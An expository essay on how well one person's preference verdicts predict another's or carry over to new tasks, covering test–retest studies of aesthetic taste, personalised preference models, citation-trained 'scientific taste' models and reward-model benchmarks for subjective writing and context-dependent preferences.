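Suppose the editor leaves and a colleague, Ben, takes over. We have 172 verdicts from the old editor and none from Ben. How well the old verdicts predict Ben's choices depends on why editors disagree. The part of the old editor's judgement of a sentence that carries over to Ben is shared taste. The rest is private taste, which is one person's lasting departure from shared taste, and noise, which changes from one occasion to the next.

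If two editors agree on 70% of pairs, their disagreement on the rest could come from private taste or noise. We can separate the two by asking both editors again a week later. If each repeats only 70% of their own answers, they agree with each other as often as with themselves, so the disagreement is all noise. If each repeats 95%, most of the disagreement comes from private taste.

This follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one editor picks A over B, and q the chance that the other does. If answers are independent, an editor repeats an answer with probability p² + (1 − p)² or q² + (1 − q)², and the two editors agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the agreement between them from their average agreement with themselves leaves

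(p − q)²

The gap is zero only if both editors have the same probabilities. Without repeated judgements we can't measure it.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports one trait on which people largely agreed and another on which they agreed much less. When people rated unfamiliar faces for gender, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all the stable variation was shared. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so individual judgement could account for much more of the stable variation.

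### Faces, landscapes and artworks

Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that psychologists had long misread Cronbach's alpha when they reported that people agree about which faces are attractive. Alpha estimates how well the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. With 80 judges, alpha reaches 0.90 even if any two judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10. A high alpha therefore shows that the average is reliable, but it is little evidence of whether individuals agree.

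Hönekopp ran three experiments in which people rated every face twice, a week apart, on a seven-point scale. The variance between the faces' average ratings measures shared taste. Private taste shows up as departures from those averages that a judge repeats a week later. Hönekopp's "beholder index" is the private share of the stable variance:

index = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

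| Judges | Faces | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 31 white judges | 77 white faces | 0.49 |
| 31 Asian, Black and white judges | 60 Asian, Black and white faces | 0.56 |
| 100 students | 54 white faces | 0.44 |

Private and shared taste were about equally strong. In the first experiment, ratings correlated at 0.40 between judges and at 0.74 between one judge's two sessions. The index excludes some judges' tendency to rate everything higher. If we count that tendency as private taste too, the index's three values rise to 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57. Pairwise comparisons can't detect that tendency.

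The index also depends heavily on which faces people see. When Hönekopp kept only the middle half of the faces by average rating, the index rose to 0.84. With only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 0.35. Private variance hardly changed, but shared variance was about ten times larger in the second set. Editors will likewise seem to have similar tastes if half the openings we show them are very bad.

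How much people agree also depends on what they are judging. In 2010 Edward Vessel and Nava Rubin had people compare pairs of pictures. According to the summary in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, each person's preferences were consistent, but people agreed much more about real-world scenes than about abstract images. Vessel and Rubin attributed this to real scenes having similar associations for most people.

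*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended this to five kinds of image, each judged by different people. Preferences for faces and landscapes were largely shared, while preferences for artworks and for building interiors and exteriors were much more individual. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed with each other more about the landscapes but were equally consistent in their own judgments of both, so noise can't explain the difference.

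Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's method to measure a similar contrast. They had 95 women rate 100 faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract artworks for liking. Private taste made up 40% of taste in faces and 75% of taste in artworks.

These shares limit how well transfer can work. If private taste is a share b of a person's stable taste, shared taste correlates with that person's stable taste at √(1 − b), which is about 0.77 for faces and 0.50 for artworks. If scores also follow a bell curve, someone who knew shared taste perfectly would predict a person's settled preference in about 78% of pairs of faces and 67% of pairs of artworks. An opening for a ghost story is probably closer to an artwork than to a landscape, but none of these studies tested prose.

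### Opposite tastes or no preference

The low agreement in the study of five kinds of image means that knowing one person's favourite is little help in predicting another's. It doesn't mean that people have opposite tastes, so the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) overstated the result when its summary said that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

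Pooled verdicts can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose 100 editors always prefer the plain sentence A and another 100 always prefer the ornate sentence B. If each judges the pair once, A wins 50% of the verdicts. A would also win about 50% if all 200 editors had no preference and picked at random. If we ask everyone again, the divided editors all repeat their answers, while only about half of the indifferent ones do.

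Real populations can be divided like this. *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder* tested people's preferences for checkerboards and line patterns that ranged from orderly to random. Most people favoured one extreme or the other, so the average described hardly anyone. *Beauty in abstract paintings* found at least three groups with different tastes, and the paintings' visual features were more strongly linked to their ratings within groups than across all participants.

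With three sentences, pooled pairs can hide even more:

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Picked first from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50% | 50% | 50% | A or C |
| Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B | 50% | 50% | 50% | B or C |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | A, B or C |

A model fitted to the pooled pairs would give all three sentences the same score in every row, since their Borda counts are equal. More verdicts of the same kind wouldn't help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on preferences, reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues. When annotators differ, we can't recover the types of annotator from pairwise preferences alone, and need rankings of at least three answers.

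In our example, knowing which verdicts came from the same person is also enough to tell the two populations apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the top row, but prefers C to B in the row below it. A dataset can record this with a code for each judge instead of a name. Discarding the codes makes the two populations indistinguishable.

### A population score with a personal correction

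When we do have the codes, we can estimate what people have in common and then adjust it for each person. If we describe sentences by features such as clarity and atmosphere, the score of sentence A for person u is

s(u, A) = Σ [w(k) + d(u, k)] · x(k, A), summing over the features k

Here x(k, A) is how much of feature k sentence A has, w(k) is the average weight people give that feature, and d(u, k) is person u's correction to that weight. A new person's corrections all start at zero, so the model's first predictions for them use only the average weights.

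The average of many judges' ratings can be a good first guess at a new person's ratings. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks and mistakes, so the average can predict that person's ratings better than another individual's ratings can. If any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.40, as in Hönekopp's first experiment, the average of a very large group correlates at √0.40, or 0.63, with a new judge's ratings.

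Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found something similar for research ideas. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, who rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. A reward model trained on the scientists' pooled preferences matched expert judgements better than reviewers matched each other's. A model can do this without any information about a particular scientist's taste.

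The population score becomes a problem when the newcomer is unusual. Suppose editors give plainness an average weight of 1, with a variance of 1 between editors, and a single verdict measures an editor's weight with an error variance of 9. The best estimate after n verdicts moves n/(n + 9) of the way from the population's weight to the weight that the verdicts suggest. On average, the estimates are:

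| Verdicts | Editor whose true weight is 1.2 | Editor whose true weight is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 1.13 | −0.25 |
| 27 | 1.15 | −0.50 |

The model suits the first editor from the start. It keeps recommending plain sentences to the second editor, who dislikes them, until about the ninth verdict. Ignoring the population score would be worse for most people, because an estimate from three verdicts alone would have a standard error of 1.7, larger than the usual difference between editors. The population score therefore reduces the average error but increases the error for the few people it describes badly.

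Someone also has to decide whose verdicts make up the population. Hume, for instance, would have included only practised judges.

### Seven quantum researchers

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model of this kind on researchers who work on quantum algorithms. They turned published papers back into proposals by rewriting the results as aims. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Seven researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals. For each researcher, the model learned from 15 verdicts and predicted the other 10.

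For researcher u, the model predicts A over B if this sum is positive:

Σ [w(k) + d(u, k)] · [s(k, A) − s(k, B)] + Σ α(r) · [a(r, A) − a(r, B)]

The first sum adds the differences on the six criteria, using population weights plus personal corrections. The second covers conditional rules, where a(r, A) records whether rule r applies to proposal A and α(r) is the rule's strength. A rule might reward novelty only in proposals that estimate their computing costs. Some rules are shared by the population and others are specific to one researcher. Fan and colleagues tested each personal rule by predicting every learning verdict from the others, and kept it only if it corrected more errors than it caused and made no correct prediction wrong.

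The "population" in this study was a panel of three language models. They chose between proposals after seeing later evidence, such as citations, and their majority verdicts trained the population's weights and rules. The human researchers' verdicts affected only the personal part.

A prediction counted as correct only if the model made it with the proposals in either order, and verdicts counted for more when the researcher was more confident in them. Random guessing would score about 0.50 if the model picked the same proposal in both orders, and 0.25 if it guessed independently each time.

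| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model shown the 15 verdicts | 0.479 |
| Language model given a profile based on them | 0.481 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| Population part only | 0.680 |
| Population part with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population part with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The full model beat every competitor, but so did its population part alone. Adding 15 personal verdicts raised the score by 0.013, or about one of the 70 test verdicts. The choice of population mattered much more. When Fan and colleagues replaced the population part with other AI judges and kept the same 15 verdicts, the score ranged from 0.583 to 0.667.

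Part of the advantage over prompted language models may also come from the scoring. The formula is designed to give the same answer whichever option comes first, whereas a prompted model can lose points by favouring one position.

The best evidence for individual taste comes from two researchers, U04 and U05, who judged the same ten test pairs and disagreed on five. A model with only a population score can't be right about both researchers on any of those five. With personal weights, the model predicted both correctly on one of the five, and adding personal rules raised that to three. Its accuracy for U04 rose from 4 out of 10 to 8 out of 10, but for U05 it fell from 7 to 6. Their combined gain of three verdicts is larger than the overall gain for all seven researchers, so personalisation probably did little for the other five.

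We also can't be sure that the two researchers' opposite verdicts reflect lasting tastes. They judged each pair once, in a single sitting, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

Personal corrections helped more where the population's preferences fitted the individual less well. For 50 simulated researchers based on real publication records, the score rose from 0.537 to 0.588. In a separate test on the real researchers with a smaller language model, the score was 0.538 with no verdicts, 0.535 with five and 0.613 with fifteen, although it did not rise steadily.

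Fan and colleagues also tried their system with 20 researchers from several fields, who browsed proposals and chose which to read, edit or adopt. They compared the personalised ranking with one from a language model that had read the person's history. When the two rankings suggested different proposals and one attracted more engagement, it was the personalised ranking's proposal 68% of the time. Nobody compared the personalised ranking with the population's, so we can't tell how much the personalisation contributed.

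### Reward models that learn from the wrong clue

Fan and colleagues' prompted language models performed poorly even though they had all 15 verdicts. Wang and colleagues' label-swapping test suggests one reason. It showed that reward models given a user's past comparisons made little use of which answers the user had preferred. Changing the prompts didn't help.

If such a model predicts users' preferences from the questions they ask, it is in effect assigning each user to a type. For example, if people who ask about tax law usually like detailed answers, the model predicts that a new user who asks about tax law will too. This prediction is right for most of them. But a user who asks the same questions and wants short answers can't easily correct the model, because it gives little weight to the choices that would reveal this difference.

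The remedy from Wang and colleagues, which adjusts some of the model's shared weights after each past verdict, has the same form as a population score with a personal correction. For a new answer Y, the correction is roughly proportional to

Σ [similarity of Y to the preferred answer − similarity of Y to the rejected answer], summing over the past verdicts

Similarity here means the dot product of the model's internal representations of two answers. Once the weights have changed, removing the past comparisons from the prompt hardly affects accuracy.

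### Judging style and demographics

If we have no verdicts from Ben, we might use those of editors of a similar age and background. The largest recent test of this idea is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, in which 23,707 people in the UK and US talked to two AI models at a time and compared them. Prolific recruits people for research and sells the resulting data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a program can't fully predict human judgements.

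Participants chose an overall winner and also compared the two models on task performance, communication style, fluidity and trust. Prolific sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how the comparisons on these qualities matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes nearly all the qualities favoured the winner, in 41% a few favoured the winner and the rest tied, and in 17% at least one favoured the loser. Participants repeated the same pattern in unrelated comparisons 2.7 times as often as expected by chance.

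That is evidence of a stable personal style, but the style may just be a habit of filling in forms a certain way. Someone who habitually ticks the same model on every scale would look like a consistent judge without having a distinctive taste. Prolific also found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation across the five ratings, which suggests that people often record one overall impression several times.

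Demographics explained very little. The share of any demographic group with a given judging style differed from the average by only about one percentage point. Prolific's headline figure of about 1% is less relevant, because the detailed result behind it concerns how much people wrote in optional comments, which is a poor measure of taste.

Groups can still differ on average. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Small differences between individuals can add up to a visible difference between large groups, but we can learn almost nothing about one person from them. A twin study reported in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* found that even identical twins disagree about which faces are attractive, mostly because of experiences unique to each person.

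Using the conversation alone, Prolific's models predicted which answer a person would pick about 66% of the time, and adding the person's profile or past judgements made almost no difference. A person's history did help predict whether they would pick a winner or call a tie. The third of choices that the models got wrong may reflect private taste they failed to capture, or it may be noise. Prolific acknowledges that telling these apart would require a test–retest study, which it hasn't run.

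### What to ask a newcomer

Since demographics are a weak guide, it makes more sense to ask Ben for a few verdicts. The most useful pairs are those on which existing editors disagree but each give the same answer a week later. If all editors prefer the same sentence, Ben's answer will probably tell us nothing new, and if editors keep changing their minds about a pair, his answer will be mostly noise.

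Knowing whether tastes form groups also helps. Suppose 95% of editors favour plain openings and 5% favour ornate ones, and members of each group pick their favoured kind 90% of the time. Each ornate opening Ben picks multiplies the odds that he belongs to the smaller group by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Two such verdicts on different pairs raise the odds from 1:19 to 81:19, a probability of 81%. In our earlier example, where weights varied smoothly around an average, the model needed about nine verdicts to stop recommending plain openings to an editor who disliked them. But we can find such groups only if the old data show which verdicts came from the same editor.

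## Transfer from one task or setting to another

Suppose the old editor stays after all, but the publisher wants safety posters instead of leaflets. If we use the editor's choices between leaflets to predict their choices between posters, the predictions can fail even though the person is the same.

### What transfer requires

Suppose we score each sentence by adding up its weighted features, with weights that may depend on the task, as in the conditioned scores described earlier. Verdicts on leaflets will then help with posters if the features that decided those verdicts also measurably distinguish the poster sentences and have roughly the same weights in both tasks.

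Posters could easily break the first condition. People have to read them from across a hallway, so type size matters. If every leaflet used the same type size, we can't learn from the leaflet verdicts how much weight to give it. The sentences proposed for the poster may also all be equally plain, in which case even a perfectly learned taste for plainness won't help us choose between them.

Ghost stories break the second condition. Let plainness be 1 for sentence A and 0 for sentence B, and suppose its weight is +2 for leaflets and −1 for ghost stories. A model that averages the two weights uses +0.5 for both tasks:

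| Task | True weight | Editor picks the plain sentence | Averaged model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaflet | +2 | 88% | 62% |
| Ghost story | −1 | 27% | 62% |

The averaged model always picks the plain sentence, which matches 88% of the editor's verdicts on leaflets but only 27% of those on ghost stories. Fitting a single weight to equal numbers of leaflet and ghost-story verdicts gives about +0.3 instead of +0.5, because pooling averages the probabilities and not the weights, but the model still makes the same picks. The averaged model can favor the plain sentence even when leaflets are a minority of the data. If they make up 40%, the average weight is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2.

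A model that lacks the features that matter gets about half of the new verdicts right, which is no better than chance. Accuracy falls below chance if the model has the right features but a weight has changed sign.

Testing a model on more leaflets would reveal neither problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes this point about reward models. It trains them on one kind of data, then tests them on other kinds without giving them any examples of those kinds. Unseen pairs of the original kind show only whether the model learned the preferences in that kind of data.

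A few verdicts from the new task are much more informative, just as Ben's first few were. Each time the editor picks an ornate sentence over a plain one, the odds that the weight is −1 rather than +2 rise about sixfold.

### Scientific taste learned from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They trained language models to tell which of two scientific papers has more citations, using 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million preprints posted up to 2024. The citation gap in each pair was at least eight and at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. The models read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing and picked one, and were rewarded for correct picks.

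Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time. This matters because citations depend on how many people work in a field and how long they have had to cite a paper. As a simplification, suppose that

expected citations of A = f(field, time) × q(A)

where q(A) is whatever makes paper A attractive to cite. In a matched pair f is the same for both papers, so A should have more citations exactly when q(A) is larger than q(B). Without matching, a model could do well by always picking the older paper or the one from the busier field. Matching therefore holds part of the context fixed, just as we compare two openings for the same leaflet. It also means that the pairs can't tell us whether a mathematics paper is better than a physics paper.

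The table shows results for an open 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
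| Attention in news, social media and policy documents | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the papers from the training period, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. Accuracy held up on papers from 2025, including those from September to December, which can't have been in the original model's training data because they appeared after its release. The score on conference reviews is high partly because the pairs were easy, since the researchers kept only submissions in the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings. The biology result is weak evidence because the improvement is only nine pairs.

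To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues also trained a version on computer science papers alone:

| Field tested | Before training | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

Compared with training on all fields, training on computer science alone produced about a third of the improvement in mathematics, two-fifths in physics and half in the other fields. The version trained on all fields also had nearly ten times as many pairs, so the difference isn't entirely due to the choice of fields.

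With an older 32-billion-parameter model, training on computer science alone worked as well as training on all fields (81.8% against 81.5% overall). The improvement appears to transfer fully, though some of it probably has little to do with taste. The smallest model scored 5% before training and 62% after, while picking at random each time would score 25%. Much of what this model learned must therefore have been how to answer in the right form and ignore the order of the papers, which helps in any field.

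### Taste or popularity

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They compare citations to Hume's standard, the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations differ from that standard because anyone who publishes can cite a paper, and people cite papers to criticise them or borrow a dataset as well as to build on them. Recent counts also can't show whether a paper's influence will last, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

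The model was asked which paper has more citations, not which is better. In one example, it reasons about how quickly a research area is changing and about "citation momentum". It is predicting other people's behaviour, just as an editor can predict that a book will be a bestseller without liking it.

Tong and colleagues built one test from pairs linked to the same computer scientist and another from pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on both, so the model doesn't rely only on famous names or fashionable subjects.

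The results on conference reviews are the best evidence that the model learned more than popularity, because reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's merits. But training also improved predictions of online attention, which is nearly the same thing as popularity, so the model may have learned what appeals to many readers, including reviewers. Some of what it learned may be hard to put into words, given the articulability gap that Spangher and colleagues found for citations. The model learned the taste of a community rather than that of individual scientists, such as the quantum researchers in the previous section.

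Direct ratings let us separate qualities that a citation count combines. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses and found that a reward model trained on a single quality, such as novelty, poorly predicted ratings of the others. A hypothesis's probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty in how willing scientists said they were to pursue it. This preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine and weakest in the social sciences. A model that learned the biologists' weights would therefore undervalue novel ideas in sociology.

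Tong and colleagues also used a citation-trained judge to train a second model to propose follow-up research ideas. In 81.5% of comparisons, a panel of three language models preferred this model's ideas to those it produced before training. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge provided the rewards, so the judge's citation training accounts for only part of the improvement. Like the judge, the panel assessed which idea would attract more citations, and nobody carried out the research.

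### Subjective writing

Reward models learn largely from comparisons in which one answer contains a mistake or is unsafe. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests them on pairs without such differences. Its dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in eight genres, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

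Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%, and 14 general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%, both close to chance. Three reward models that reason in writing before judging did better on the whole, and one of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. However, several of the general language models also reasoned before answering, and they had no consistent advantage.

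Later results cast doubt on the 81.8% score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for the same model. The best score in that comparison, 63.2%, went to a system that writes its own criteria for each request before judging. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), eight judges scored between 51% and 64% on a sample of the dataset. Written criteria clearly helped only GPT-5.2, which rose from 53% to 57%. GPT-5.2 also gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the texts, compared with 11% for Kimi K2.6. More recent models may do better.

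Accuracy in the original study varied widely by genre. These are results for four of the judges in English:

| Judge | Functional documents | Fiction | Poetry | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral (reward model) | 65% | 63% | 72% | 78% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 74% | 71% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 66% | 80% | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 | 55% | 47% | 72% | 22% |

Some of this variation is noise. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 23 English scripts and 11 Chinese poems, so one reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry is two correct answers out of 11. Two reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

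On the scripts, 13 of the 14 general language models scored below 50%. They all judged the same few pairs, so their results are not independent. But scores this far below chance suggest that the models favoured something the annotators marked down.

The instructions may explain part of the mismatch. Annotators had separate standards for each genre. Scripts were supposed to include stage directions, proposals to follow the usual format, and internet humour to deliberately break ordinary logic. The language models were told only to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance, so the annotators' standards were hidden context. A judge that always rewards clear logic will do well on proposals and badly on absurd jokes, much like the model that uses +0.5 for both leaflets and ghost stories.

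The researchers tried to match the texts for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A judge could therefore score better by favouring longer texts, and would lose that advantage on tasks where the better text is shorter.

Training on preferences from the target task seems to help. *StoryAlign* (2026) trains reward models on preferences between stories and uses them to pick the best of 16 stories for each prompt. On a separate writing test, their picks scored higher than those of other reward models, although the models still had difficulty separating the best story from several good, similar ones written by language models. Describing the desired style in the prompt helps less than we might hope. In Zhou and Li's tests of such prompts, the best ordinary reward models chose correctly between two answers about 73% of the time for chat and 68% for writing.

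### When a preference should not decide

The editor's preference reverses between leaflets and ghost stories. In other cases, the preference stays the same, but something else should determine the choice. *PairPref* tests whether language models can recognise such cases. In both halves of a pair, the user asks the same question and has the same preference. In the earlier coffee example, the user has enough credit for hand-poured coffee in one half and only enough for coffee from the urn in the other.

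GPT-5.5 wrote the 1,227 pairs, based on 45 preferences. The pairs vary eight kinds of circumstance, including who the recommendation is for and what time and resources are available. The model being tested sees the preference in a list with 15 others. In one test, it chooses from four replies: one follows the preference, two set it aside and one is off topic. Choosing at random would get both situations in a pair right 12.5% of the time, while always or never following the preference would score zero. In the other test, the model writes its own replies.

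| Model | Selecting: followed when it fits | Selecting: followed when it doesn't | Selecting: both right | Writing: followed in both | Writing: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 12% | 66% | 89% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 76% | 18% | 60% | 84% | 11% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 18% | 58% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 15% | 58% | 71% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 23% | 58% | 75% | 18% |
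| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76% | 23% | 55% | 81% | 14% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72% | 20% | 54% | 81% | 13% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 24% | 92% | 4% |

The list of replies may help models in the selection test by showing that setting the preference aside is an option.

Better retrieval of relevant memories wouldn't solve the problem. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. A user's taste in coffee is relevant to any question about what coffee to order, even if the user can't afford their favorite.

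The researchers also told the models that a preference can be true without applying. With this instruction, Claude Opus 5 wrongly selected the preference 4% of the time instead of 12%, and GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable replies for 27% of pairs instead of 18%. But seven of the eight models also became less likely to select the preference when it applied.

These scores depend on judgements about what the user ought to want, since no real user judged the advice. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might rather go without than drink from an urn, so the advice to skip the coffee may have been right. In 200 revised pairs, two annotators almost always agreed about when the preference applied, but a particular coffee drinker might still choose differently. The researchers also excluded written replies that offered both options without choosing, although offering both may be the best answer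 when the user's wishes are unclear.

### Failed transfer and preferences that do not apply

Suppose the editor, who loves ornate ghost stories, is buying one for a colleague who likes plain prose. A model trained on the editor's verdicts recommends an ornate book. It is right about the editor's taste, but that taste shouldn't decide the gift. The editor's own judgement should decide the choice of safety poster, however. If the model gets that choice wrong because it never learned about type size, the transfer has failed, and more verdicts on posters would correct it. The gift recommendation wouldn't improve with more verdicts on the editor's favourite ghost stories, which would only make the model more confident in the wrong book.

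We can write the difference as a formula for the editor's choice in situation c:

log-odds of A over B = g(c) · w · [x(A) − x(B)] + [r(c, A) − r(c, B)]

Here x is the amount of a feature, such as ornateness, and w is how much the editor likes that feature. The factor g(c), which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much the editor's own taste counts in situation c. The term r covers everything else that matters in that situation, such as the colleague's taste.

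Even if we know r, we can learn only the product of g and w from choices in a single situation. If ornateness has no effect on the editor's choice of gift, the editor may be setting their own taste aside (g = 0) or may no longer care about ornateness (w = 0). To find out which, we can ask "Which do you like better?" as well as "Which would you give?", because the answer to the first question depends on w alone.

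A system that confuses the two will make errors in both directions. If it treats the gift as evidence of the editor's own taste, it will start recommending plain ghost stories for the editor to read. But if it treats every choice of an ornate ghost story as an exception to a general taste for plain prose, it will never learn that the weight for ghost stories is −1.
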